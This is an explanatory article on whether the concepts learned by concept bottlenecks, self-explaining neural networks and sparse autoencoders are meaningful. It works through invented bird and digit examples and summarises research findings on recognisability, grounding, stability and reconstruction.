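# Concept-based explanations: are the concepts that autoencoders learn meaningful?

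## What concept-based explanations are, and what "meaningful" can mean

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output using a few higher-level properties of the input, such as colours, parts, shapes or topics, rather than pixels or the activity of single neurons. Each property is called a concept, and a concept score is the number a model computes for how strongly a concept is present in an input. For a photograph of a bird, the explanation might be "sparrow, because of a striped chest and a white throat". In some methods, people choose the concepts and label examples of them. In others, a network learns the concepts from data, often with an autoencoder (a network that learns to turn its input into a code and rebuild the input from it), and someone names them afterwards. These names are guesses about what the network has learned, and researchers have devised several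 quite different ways to test them.

The field has no agreed definition of a concept. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, quote one from *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey by Poeta and colleagues. It defines a concept, roughly, as a high-level feature of the input that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision. A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write that a principled definition is still missing, and propose treating a concept as a set of data points. "Striped chest", for example, is the set of all images that show one. The images that activate a unit inside a network also form a set, so the two sets can be compared.

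### Why pixels and neurons make poor explanations

A common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which marks each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the score of the predicted class. The map shows which regions are important but not why, so a bright patch on a bird's chest could mean that the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. Each map also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how a model recognises sparrows in general has to look through many maps and form an impression.

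In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues measured how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers studied saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

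People reason about images in terms of properties that no single pixel has. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives the example of doctors, who look for ruggedness, irregularity or elongation in tissue when they suspect a tumour. These properties are natural units for an explanation.

The standard approach now represents a concept as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. Some methods instead tie one concept to one neuron. A single neuron's activations are easy to read off, but Lee and colleagues note that this approach can be too simple, because networks spread information over many neurons.

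### One photograph, worked through

Suppose a classifier receives a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a small brown bird on a fence post. With three colour values per pixel, the photograph contains about 268,000 numbers. The concept encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into concept scores, reduces these numbers to three scores. For each species, the rest of the model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. The numbers in this example are invented.

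| Concept | Score | Weight for sparrow | Contribution | Weight for flycatcher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −1.0 | −0.90 |
| White throat | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| Red wing | 0.05 | −3.0 | −0.15 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 2.45 | | 0.25 |

The prediction is sparrow, and the explanation lists the two largest contributions to its total, the striped chest and the white throat. The explanation leaves out that the white throat adds more to the flycatcher's total than to the sparrow's, so the sparrow scored higher than the flycatcher because of the stripes. If a birdwatcher sees that the "stripes" are the shadow of a twig and sets that score to 0, the sparrow's total falls to 0.65, the flycatcher's rises to 1.15, and the prediction changes.

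This arrangement is called a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it from older work and adapted it to modern networks. A function g maps the input x to concept scores, and a function f maps those scores to the class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Each training input must be labelled with the right concepts as well as the right class. Because the input can influence the prediction only through the concept scores, the design is meant to let a user inspect the scores to see what the prediction is based on, and correct a wrong score to see how the prediction changes.

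Koh and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on knee X-rays, then replaced the predicted scores for features such as bone spurs with the radiologists' values. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In one version, however, they had trained both functions together and put too much emphasis on the final grade. Its concept scores drifted away from the radiologists' concepts, and replacing them with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Correction therefore works only to the extent that a score measures the concept it is named after. A score may also carry extra information about the class, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes as a threat to both promises.

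The bird images in this research usually come from CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 Flickr photos of 200 species that Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Online workers annotated each image with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of which cover the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Telling the species apart is hard, since many sparrows look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers. Because the annotations are noisy, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the majority label for each attribute, then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts.

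### Where the concepts come from

In a concept bottleneck, people supply the concepts before training. They can also supply concepts for a network that is already trained, as in the method of concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues posted in 2017 and published in 2018. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records how one layer of the network responds to each. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of responses, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the vector for "striped". The analyst then checks, for every zebra picture, whether moving the layer's response a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The share of zebra pictures whose score would rise measures how important stripes are to the network's "zebra" score. A few examples can be enough. With 30 pictures for each concept,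 the method rated "arms" as more important for recognising dumbbells than the other concepts tried.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that someone must first think of the concept. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, and people may not ask about the one that matters.

A classifier can also learn its concepts during training, at the same time as its task. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks (2018) do this, expressing each prediction in terms of a small set of learned "basis concepts". Their concept encoder is one half of an autoencoder. The encoder turns an input of many numbers into a code of only a few, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both halves so that the rebuilt input resembles the original, which forces the code to keep whatever distinguishes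 one input from another. Each unit of the code, called a latent, is a candidate concept.

For bird photographs, the code might keep plumage, but it might equally keep the pose or the colour of the sky, because training for reconstruction alone doesn't make a latent match a concept that people have a word for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want a code that is not only faithful but also represents each input with a few concepts that do not overlap and that people understand immediately. To help people understand each concept, they show the training images that score highest on its latent.

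Finally, researchers can extract concepts from a network that has already been trained. Ghorbani and colleagues cut the pictures of one class into segments at three levels of detail, ran the segments through a trained classifier, and grouped those that produced similar responses. They discarded the outliers and used Kim and colleagues' method to score the importance of each remaining group. A person looking at a group could then call it "wheel" or "police logo". Since 2023 the main tool for this work has been the sparse autoencoder, which has many latents but activates only a few for any one input. Researchers first used it this way on language models, and in 2024 Lee and colleagues were still suggesting it as something to try on vision models. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies one to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. For each latent, a multimodal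 language model summarizes the highest-scoring images, and the summary becomes the concept's name.

Learned concepts don't require human labelling and can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. But *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) stresses that nobody controls what the model learns, and rates such concepts as less reliable for that reason.

### Five questions inside "meaningful"

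When a paper reports that its concepts are meaningful, it may have tested any of five things.

In one sense, a concept is meaningful if people recognise it. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six image segments and asked them to find the one that did not belong. Participants succeeded 99% of the time for automatically discovered concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled, so the concepts were coherent. They agreed less on what to call them. When asked to describe a discovered concept in one word, a little over half of the participants on average chose the same word or a synonym.

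People recognize a concept from a few examples, usually the clearest ones. Alignment with human categories is stricter, because the concept should be active in exactly those inputs that people label with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a match between the images that activate a unit and the images that people have in mind. In a related check, Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining network with ten learned concepts on the knee X-rays, then tried to recover the radiologists' ten features from weighted combinations of those concepts. The error was 0.68, no better than for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the concept bottlenecks.

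A concept's score can agree with human labels but depend on the wrong evidence. If nearly every striped chest in a dataset belongs to a bird with brown wings, a model can get "striped chest" right by looking at wings. A score is grounded if it depends on the evidence its name refers to, which can be tested by changing that evidence. Human labels do not guarantee grounding. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the scores of concept bottlenecks back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) altered the regions of medical images that belonged to a concept, such as a lesion or a blood vessel, and recorded how the concept's score changed. How strongly the score depended on those regions varied so much between concepts that the paper recommends auditing each concept separately.

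None of this shows that the concept affects the prediction. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that highlights the cat in a picture when the model relied on the litter box. The usual test is to remove concepts and see how the output changes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps only the concepts with the largest contributions, or deletes them, and compares the result with doing the same to an equal number of random concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures. A concept that affects the prediction may still be a poor reason for it. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that the researchers inspected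 contained a jersey.

The last of the five is reproducibility, meaning that the same concept appears again when training starts from another random seed. Kim and colleagues built a mild form of this check into their method. They refit each concept vector, typically 500 times, against fresh sets of random pictures, and dropped concepts whose importance was not consistently different from chance. The test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras. But the network and the examples of dots stayed the same, whereas a retrained autoencoder has to find the concept again without any examples.

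Different tests of whether a latent is meaningful can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose the photographs that score highest on latent 17 of an autoencoder in a bird classifier all show birds with streaked chests, and nearly everyone who sees them suggests the name "striped chest". Yet the latent is active in only 300 of the 1,000 photographs that annotators gave that label. Painting over the chests hardly changes the scores, but replacing the tall grass behind the birds lowers them sharply. The birds photographed in tall grass happened to be sparrows, and setting latent 17 to zero changes many "sparrow" predictions to something else. A second training run produces no latent that is active in a similar set of photographs.

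Latent 17 is recognisable and affects the prediction, but it fails the other three tests. A user who reads "sparrow, because of a striped chest" learns which latent the model used but is misled about what it responds to. Conversely, a bottleneck trained on good labels could have a "striped chest" score that people recognise and that agrees with the annotators, drops when the stripes disappear and comes back in every training run. That score would still barely affect the prediction if its weights to all 200 species were close to zero.

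## Self-explaining neural networks: basis concepts learned during training

The self-explaining neural network (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learns its concepts without labels. Like the sparrow classifier, it multiplies concept scores by weights and adds up the products, but a second network computes new weights for every input. This makes the model more flexible. It also lets the input affect the prediction through the weights, without passing through the concepts.

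### From a linear model to a self-explaining one

The design starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret such a model. Its features are usually measured quantities. Each coefficient shows how strongly a feature affects the prediction, and in which direction. No feature changes the effect of another, because the model only adds their products.

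A linear model is too simple for most images, so self-explaining neural networks let the coefficients depend on the input: f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ, where a neural network computes θ(x). With no further constraint, this model would lose the interpretability of a linear one, since the network could produce quite different coefficients for two nearly identical images. Self-explaining neural networks therefore require θ to change slowly. Near any one input, the model should behave almost like a linear model with fixed coefficients, even if the coefficients are very different for a distant input.

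The next step replaces pixels with a small number k of basis concepts. A concept encoder h turns the input into k concept scores, and the model becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

In the version relevant here, the encoder is half of an autoencoder, though it could also consist of expert-designed filters or distances to typical examples. The values θᵢ(x) are called relevances. The last component, the aggregator, combines the k products. The definition allows any aggregator that keeps the products separate and never reverses their sign, and the experiments use a plain sum. With several classes, the relevance network outputs one relevance for each pair of concept and class.

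In an invented example, a SENN with three concepts receives a handwritten 9:

| Concept | Score | Relevance for 9 | Contribution | Relevance for 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −1.0 | −0.90 |
| Diagonal stroke | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Flat base | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 2.80 | | −0.53 |

The model predicts 9, mainly because of the loop. The same concept could have a different relevance for another picture, so the table explains only this prediction, not how the model recognises 9s in general. Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and a fellow student, who rebuilt the model for a course, warn in their blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that relevances mean little without the concept scores, because a score can be negative, and a positive relevance then counts against the class.

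### The three terms of the loss

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

loss = L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h.

L_y is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the model gives the right class a low probability. L_h is the reconstruction loss, which measures how much the decoder's output differs from the original input.

L_θ is the term that keeps the model locally linear:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖.

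Here ∇f(x) records how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and Jₕ(x) records the same for each concept score. The product θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) is therefore the rate at which the output would change if the relevances stayed frozen at their current values. By the product rule, when the aggregator is a sum,

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x).

The first sum is the part with the relevances held fixed. Subtracting it leaves the second sum, so L_θ measures how much of the output's change comes from changes in the relevances. It is zero if they are constant. The penalty does not directly limit ∇h, so the concept scores can change arbitrarily fast as long as the relevances stay constant.

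The weight λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability. In practice the relevance network is at least as large as the concept encoder and often much larger, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely mainly on it for the model's power. For colour photographs, they gave the encoder two convolutional layers and the relevance network five.

### Fidelity, diversity and grounding

Because nobody specifies which concepts the encoder should learn, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set out three criteria for a good set of basis concepts.

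Fidelity means that the concept scores preserve the relevant information in the input. The reconstruction loss encourages this, because a decoder can't rebuild what the code has lost, but it competes with the classification loss and may not be enough. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tracked how much information the scores carried about the image and about the class. In most of the older models they tested, information about the class rose during training while information about the image fell, and SENN's reconstruction loss did not prevent the fall. A more basic problem is that many different codes can rebuild the same images equally well.

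Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input. Training encourages this through sparsity, a pressure to leave most concepts inactive for any one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not write a separate sparsity term in the loss, though in their appendix they call ξ a sparsity strength and set it to 0.00002. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* interprets L_h as reconstruction and sparsity together. It also objects that sparsity limits how many concepts are active without keeping them distinct. One latent might respond to both the thickness and the roundness of a digit, and two latents might share most of their content.

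Grounding means that people can understand a concept immediately. Here the word is closer to recognisability than to whether a score depends on the right evidence. Nothing in the loss enforces grounding. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely on showing each concept's highest-scoring training examples, but they select these after training, so the selection does not affect the encoder. Any latent has some highest-scoring examples, whether or not they share anything a person could name. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* calls the choice of display arbitrary, because the lowest-scoring examples would be just as legitimate and could suggest another name for the same latent.

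A reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS argued that whether people can interpret the learned features depends on how training measures the difference between an input and its reconstruction. A measure that ignored noise and compared only the features people care about would require detailed knowledge of those features for the whole dataset. Without that knowledge, the reviewer argued, nothing ensures that people will find the learned features easier to interpret than the raw input. This reviewer recommended rejection, while another called the paper's intuition brilliant. The objection is a reason to test whether people can interpret the learned concepts, not proof that they can't.

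### What the first experiments found

Most of the original evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reached 99.11% accuracy with no stability penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7% with the strongest one they tried (λ = 1), so the explanations barely reduced accuracy on this task. But MNIST is easy, and these figures don't measure whether the concepts are meaningful.

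To show what the concepts looked like, they trained a version with only a few, so that digits had to share them. One concept counted strongly towards the prediction for both of the digits they displayed. From its top examples, they interpreted it as diagonal strokes, which they noted occur mostly in 7s. They described another concept as stylised 2s. "Diagonal stroke" is a reasonable name for the first concept, but the same examples might justify "7", which would make the concept a class under another name. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, in retelling the example, describes the first concept as a horizontal dash and a diagonal stroke, and remarks that such explanations "require some imagination".

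On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model classified 78.56% of test images correctly. Its concepts mostly represented conspicuous colours and patterns, and one represented stripes and vertical lines. In one case the model misclassified a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". This explanation is useful for diagnosing the mistake, but it also shows that the concepts were far from parts of the animal such as antlers and legs.

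Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether relevances reflect real influence. They set one concept's relevance to zero, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and compared the drops with the relevances. Since the model sums the products of concepts and relevances, this removes exactly what the explanation attributed to the concept. The test therefore confirms that the explanation describes the calculation, but it can't distinguish a diagonal-stroke detector from a meaningless latent. The paper's only evidence that the concepts are meaningful is Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own reading of the pictures. They ran no study in which other people tried to recognise, name or use the concepts.

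*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student attempt to repeat the results, matched the original accuracy on MNIST and on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with risk scores. But raising λ reduced accuracy much more than the original paper reported, and the students had trouble finding any example whose explanation made sense. They did not conclude that the original results were invalid, since many details of training could account for the difference.

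*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) later compared SENN's concepts with human ones directly. It trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST and measured how strongly the relevance of each correlated with the relevance of human concepts such as loops and lines. One learned concept correlated with vertical lines (0.71), another with horizontal lines (0.71) and a third with loops (0.57). The other two matched none of the human concepts tested. So a SENN can find something like the strokes that people see, at least on digits, but a user would not know in advance which of its concepts had a familiar counterpart.

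SENN does worse on bird photographs than on MNIST digits. De Santis and colleagues paired learned concepts with human labels and scored each pair from 0 to 1 by F1, which is high only if the concept is active for most images that have the label and few that lack it. SENN averaged 0.61 on a version of MNIST where the labels were the ten digits, and 0.41 on CUB, the bird dataset. It also classified only 44.8% of the bird images correctly, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary network built on the same image encoder, a much larger loss of accuracy than the MNIST results had suggested. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, similarly describes concepts learned without labels as often abstract and hard to put into words.

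### A stability measure that misses the concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put particular weight on stability, the requirement that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measured it by searching the neighbourhood of an input x for the nearby input x′ that makes this ratio largest:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

A small ratio means the explanation is stable. SENN was clearly more stable than popular methods that explain a network after training. In the experiments on tabular data, the "concepts" were the input columns, so the denominator was the change in the input and the comparison was fair.

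Dividing by the change in concept scores becomes a problem when the concepts are learned. Suppose a slight smudge on the invented 9 moves its relevances by 0.1 and its concept scores by 0.1. The ratio is 1. Another smudge also moves the relevances by 0.1, but changes the scores for loop, stroke and base from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. That is a change of about 1.14, so the ratio falls to 0.09. By this measure the explanation is now about eleven times as stable, even though it has lost its loop and gained a flat base. A jump in the concept scores makes the result look better because the formula allows the relevances to change more when the scores do. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still divides by the change in the concept scores.

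Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* that such jumps are easy to produce. They used the original SENN code to train a model with 12 concepts on MNIST. They then searched for a small change to an image of a 9 that would bring its concept scores close to those of an image of a 2, with a penalty for any change that made the model stop predicting 9. The altered image still looked like a 9 and the model still classified it as one, but its concept scores resembled those of a 2, while the relevances hardly changed.

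They repeated the attack across the test set, comparing each altered image with random images of other digits. The concept scores of an altered image were typically closer to those of an image of another digit than an unaltered image's scores were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit, so someone who looked only at the scores could not have noticed the alteration.

Zheng and colleagues had expected the relevances to change along with the concepts, and they left open why this did not happen. The reason may be that the relevance network takes the image as its input, not the concept scores, so an attack aimed at the encoder can leave the relevances almost unchanged. In the invented example, the altered scores combined with the old relevances give 0.95 for "9" and 0.48 for "2", so the prediction is still "9". A genuine 2 could have the same three scores and still be classified as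 a 2, because the relevance network would produce different relevances for that image.

This separates SENN from a concept bottleneck, where the input can affect the prediction only through the concept scores. In a SENN, information about the class can also reach the prediction through the relevances. The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the autoencoder also raised this, objecting that computing relevances with a neural network only moves the uninterpretable part of the model.

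Keeping the relevances constant does not solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier model whose concept scores are distances to learned example images, or prototypes. Its weights are the same for every input, so its stability ratio is exactly zero, the best possible value. Yet a small alteration to an image of a 2 increased its distance from a prototype of a 2 from 0.23 to 1.29, and the nearest prototype became a 0. The model still predicted 2. To address this, Zheng and colleagues suggested training the encoder on such altered images or requiring h itself to change slowly with the input.

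### Repairs to the concept encoder

Several groups kept the basic architecture and tried to make it learn better concepts. One idea was to replace the plain autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each input as a distribution over possible codes instead of a single code. A penalty pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution, in which the latent variables are independent of each other. Researchers multiply the penalty by a factor β to strengthen this pull, hoping that each latent variable will represent one independent property, such as the slant of a digit, which they call disentangling.

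*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post, describes one such model, which uses two of these autoencoders. The first one's decoder also receives the digit's label, so its code can specialise in style, such as rotation or line thickness. The second is the concept encoder, and its decoder receives the style code, so the concepts don't have to store style. The resulting model was about as accurate as SENN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its codes formed a smoother space, and decoding a slightly disturbed code more often produced a recognisable digit. Its concepts did not clearly overlap less than SENN's. The smoothness test disturbed the code, not the image, so it does not show that the encoder would withstand the kind of attack Zheng and colleagues used.

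The student paper *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* introduced DiSENN, a simpler version with one variational autoencoder. Instead of the top examples for a concept, it shows a row of images made by varying one latent and decoding the results, so a viewer can see a digit grow wider or tilt. This covers much more of the latent's range than a few extreme examples do. But two of the displayed concepts still overlapped, and the method has not worked well on photographs. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) compared six kinds of model on photographs and drawings of objects, and DiSENN was the least accurate.

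In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) dropped the relevance network and attached a concept encoder, a decoder and a small concept-based classifier to an ordinary image network. The model can train without concept labels, but it can also use labels or self-supervision, a task whose answers are generated from the data itself (here, predicting from the concept scores how far an image had been rotated). They tested the model on CUB and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes, and measured the distance between the learned concepts and the human labels.

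| Model | Accuracy, AwA2 | Accuracy, CUB | Distance from labels, AwA2 | Distance from labels, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 76.4% | 58.8% | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, no concept labels | 81.0% | 63.1% | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Concept bottleneck | 81.6% | 64.2% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, with concept labels | 85.7% | 65.3% | 0.89 | 1.14 |

Without labels, the new design improved accuracy by more than four percentage points but brought the concepts only slightly closer to the human ones. Most of the improvement in the concepts came from the labels. Self-supervision had a small effect. On CUB, it raised the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts alone from 61.5% to 61.8%.

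This more accurate model makes its predictions with the image network, bypassing the concepts. The concept-based classifier is trained to agree with those predictions, but on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it disagreed for about one image in ten. For those images, the explanation supports a different answer from the one the model gave. Sarkar and colleagues also observed that each concept learned on CIFAR-10 corresponded to features of a single class, so using such a concept to explain a prediction of "cat" adds little beyond saying that the image looks like a cat.

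Contrastive learning can also guide the concepts, by training a network to give related images similar codes and unrelated images different ones. *C-SENN* (2022) added it to SENN to make the concepts easier to understand, and also reported higher accuracy. Sinha and colleagues used it to make concepts consistent across domains, so that a photograph and a sketch of an alarm clock would activate the same ones. They also trained the concept scores within each class to be similar to one another and close to a shared prototype.

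The paper measured consistency by taking two images of the same class and dividing the number of concepts that both activated by the number that at least one activated. For SENN, the average overlap on object images was between 0.21 and 0.31, depending on the domain, so the explanations of two alarm clocks, for example, had little in common. The paper's full method raised the overlap to between 0.47 and 0.71. BotCL, an earlier model also trained for consistency, did about as well.

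This reduces a real defect, but the training rewarded much the same thing that the test measured. Since there were as many concepts as classes, a model could also score perfectly by assigning one concept to each class. The example images give some evidence that it did not always do this, since one concept grouped alarm clocks with rotary telephones, apparently because both have round faces.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) went furthest from the original design. Its model has no autoencoder and no relevance network. It keeps 50 features of an ordinary image network and uses about five of them for each class. Only the weights are quantised, meaning restricted to a few values. Each weight is positive, negative or zero, and all nonzero weights have the same size. Because the weights are the same for every image, a user can see how the model recognises a species in general,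 and the model can no longer encode the class in the relevances instead of the concepts. The model classified 85.9% of the CUB images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the unrestricted network. On a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background during training but not in the test, it scored 67.3% against 39.4%, so its features depended much less on the background.

Q-SENN keeps the three demands but measures them differently. It measures fidelity by classification accuracy, and diversity by how much a class's features differ in the parts of the image they respond to. For grounding, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated how much more active each feature was on images with its best-matching CUB attribute than on images without it, relative to the feature's average activity. Q-SENN scored 2.2, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary network and 3.0 for a concept bottleneck trained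 on the attributes.

Quantising the weights had opposite effects on the two measures related to grounding. It cut the share of a decision that rested on the most important feature from 47% to 30%, which suggests that the features became less specific to one class. But the version without quantised weights matched the attributes better, at 3.1. This may be partly because a feature that responds to just one species scores highly on any rare attribute of that species. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interpretability for humans would take experiments with human subjects, which they left to future work.

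## Sparse autoencoders: finding concepts in a trained network and naming them

A SENN usually learns a handful of concepts, and Q-SENN keeps 50. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts thousands from an already trained network by learning to reconstruct the activations in one of its layers instead of the pixels. Training keeps most of the SAE's latents at zero because its code is much longer than its input, and without this constraint it could copy the input without discovering anything.

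### Why a network might hold more concepts than neurons

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for concepts in sparse autoencoders, mentions an image network whose early layers contained recognisable edge and stripe detectors, but treats this as a lucky exception.

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

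x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where x is the list of activations of n neurons, each f is the direction of one feature, and nearly all of the amounts a are zero. The number of features m is much larger than n. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. Such directions interfere slightly, which does little harm if few of them are in use at once. A photograph of a sparrow doesn't need the directions for trombones or traffic lights. If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron looks muddled because many directions pass through it, and the directions are the better place to look for concepts.

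A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. But it produces a dictionary for any set of activations, so getting one is not evidence for the hypothesis.

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the code is usually two to over 100 times as long as the number of neurons in the layer. Early work on small language models found latents for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers have since applied the method to large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

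### One vector, encoded and rebuilt

The encoder and decoder are each a single layer:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc holds the weights with which one latent reads the activations x. The function σ sets most of the results to zero, and the remaining values form the code z. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂, and together these columns are the dictionary. In the basic version, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is

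‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activation in the code, and λ sets its weight.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three latents. The input is x = (3, 1), the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and every encoder bias is −0.5.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | After the bias | Code |
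|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Water | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Night | (−0.8, −0.6) | −3 | −3.5 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). The input is (3, 1), so the squared error is 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 3 and the loss is 3.5. A code of 3, 1 and 0 would rebuild the input perfectly, but its loss would be 4. The penalty therefore makes training produce values that are too small, which is called shrinkage.

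Researchers judge reconstructions by their explained variance. To compute it, they average the squared error over many inputs, divide it by the average squared error they would get by always guessing the average activation, and subtract the result from one.

### How the variants enforce sparsity

Researchers use the L1 penalty because they can't train directly on the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Besides causing shrinkage, the L1 penalty can be lowered without making the code sparser. Halving every value in the code and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, the basic sparse autoencoder fixes the length of each direction at 1.

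Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU. Each latent has a learned threshold, and values below it become zero while values above it pass through unchanged. In the example, with no bias and thresholds of 0.8, the code would be 3, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction would be exact. The penalty is now the number of active latents, and training uses an approximate gradient to handle the jumps. The drawback is that researchers cannot set this number directly and have to try several penalty strengths until they get roughly the sparsity they want.

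A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. With k = 1, the example keeps only "stripes" and rebuilds (3, 0). Latents that are never among the k largest would stop learning, so an extra loss term trains these "dead" latents to rebuild whatever the active ones missed.

TopK allows as many latents for an image of a blank wall as for one of a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole training batch, keeping the n × k largest values across n inputs. Suppose k = 1 and the example's batch contains a second, weaker input, (0.4, 0.2). The two largest values both come from the first input, so the decoder rebuilds it exactly, while the second input keeps no latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so an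 input's code no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch. On the language model GPT-2, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK. It also did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2, but the comparison with JumpReLU on a larger model gave mixed results. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not test whether people could interpret the latents, and argued only that they should be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two designs are similar.

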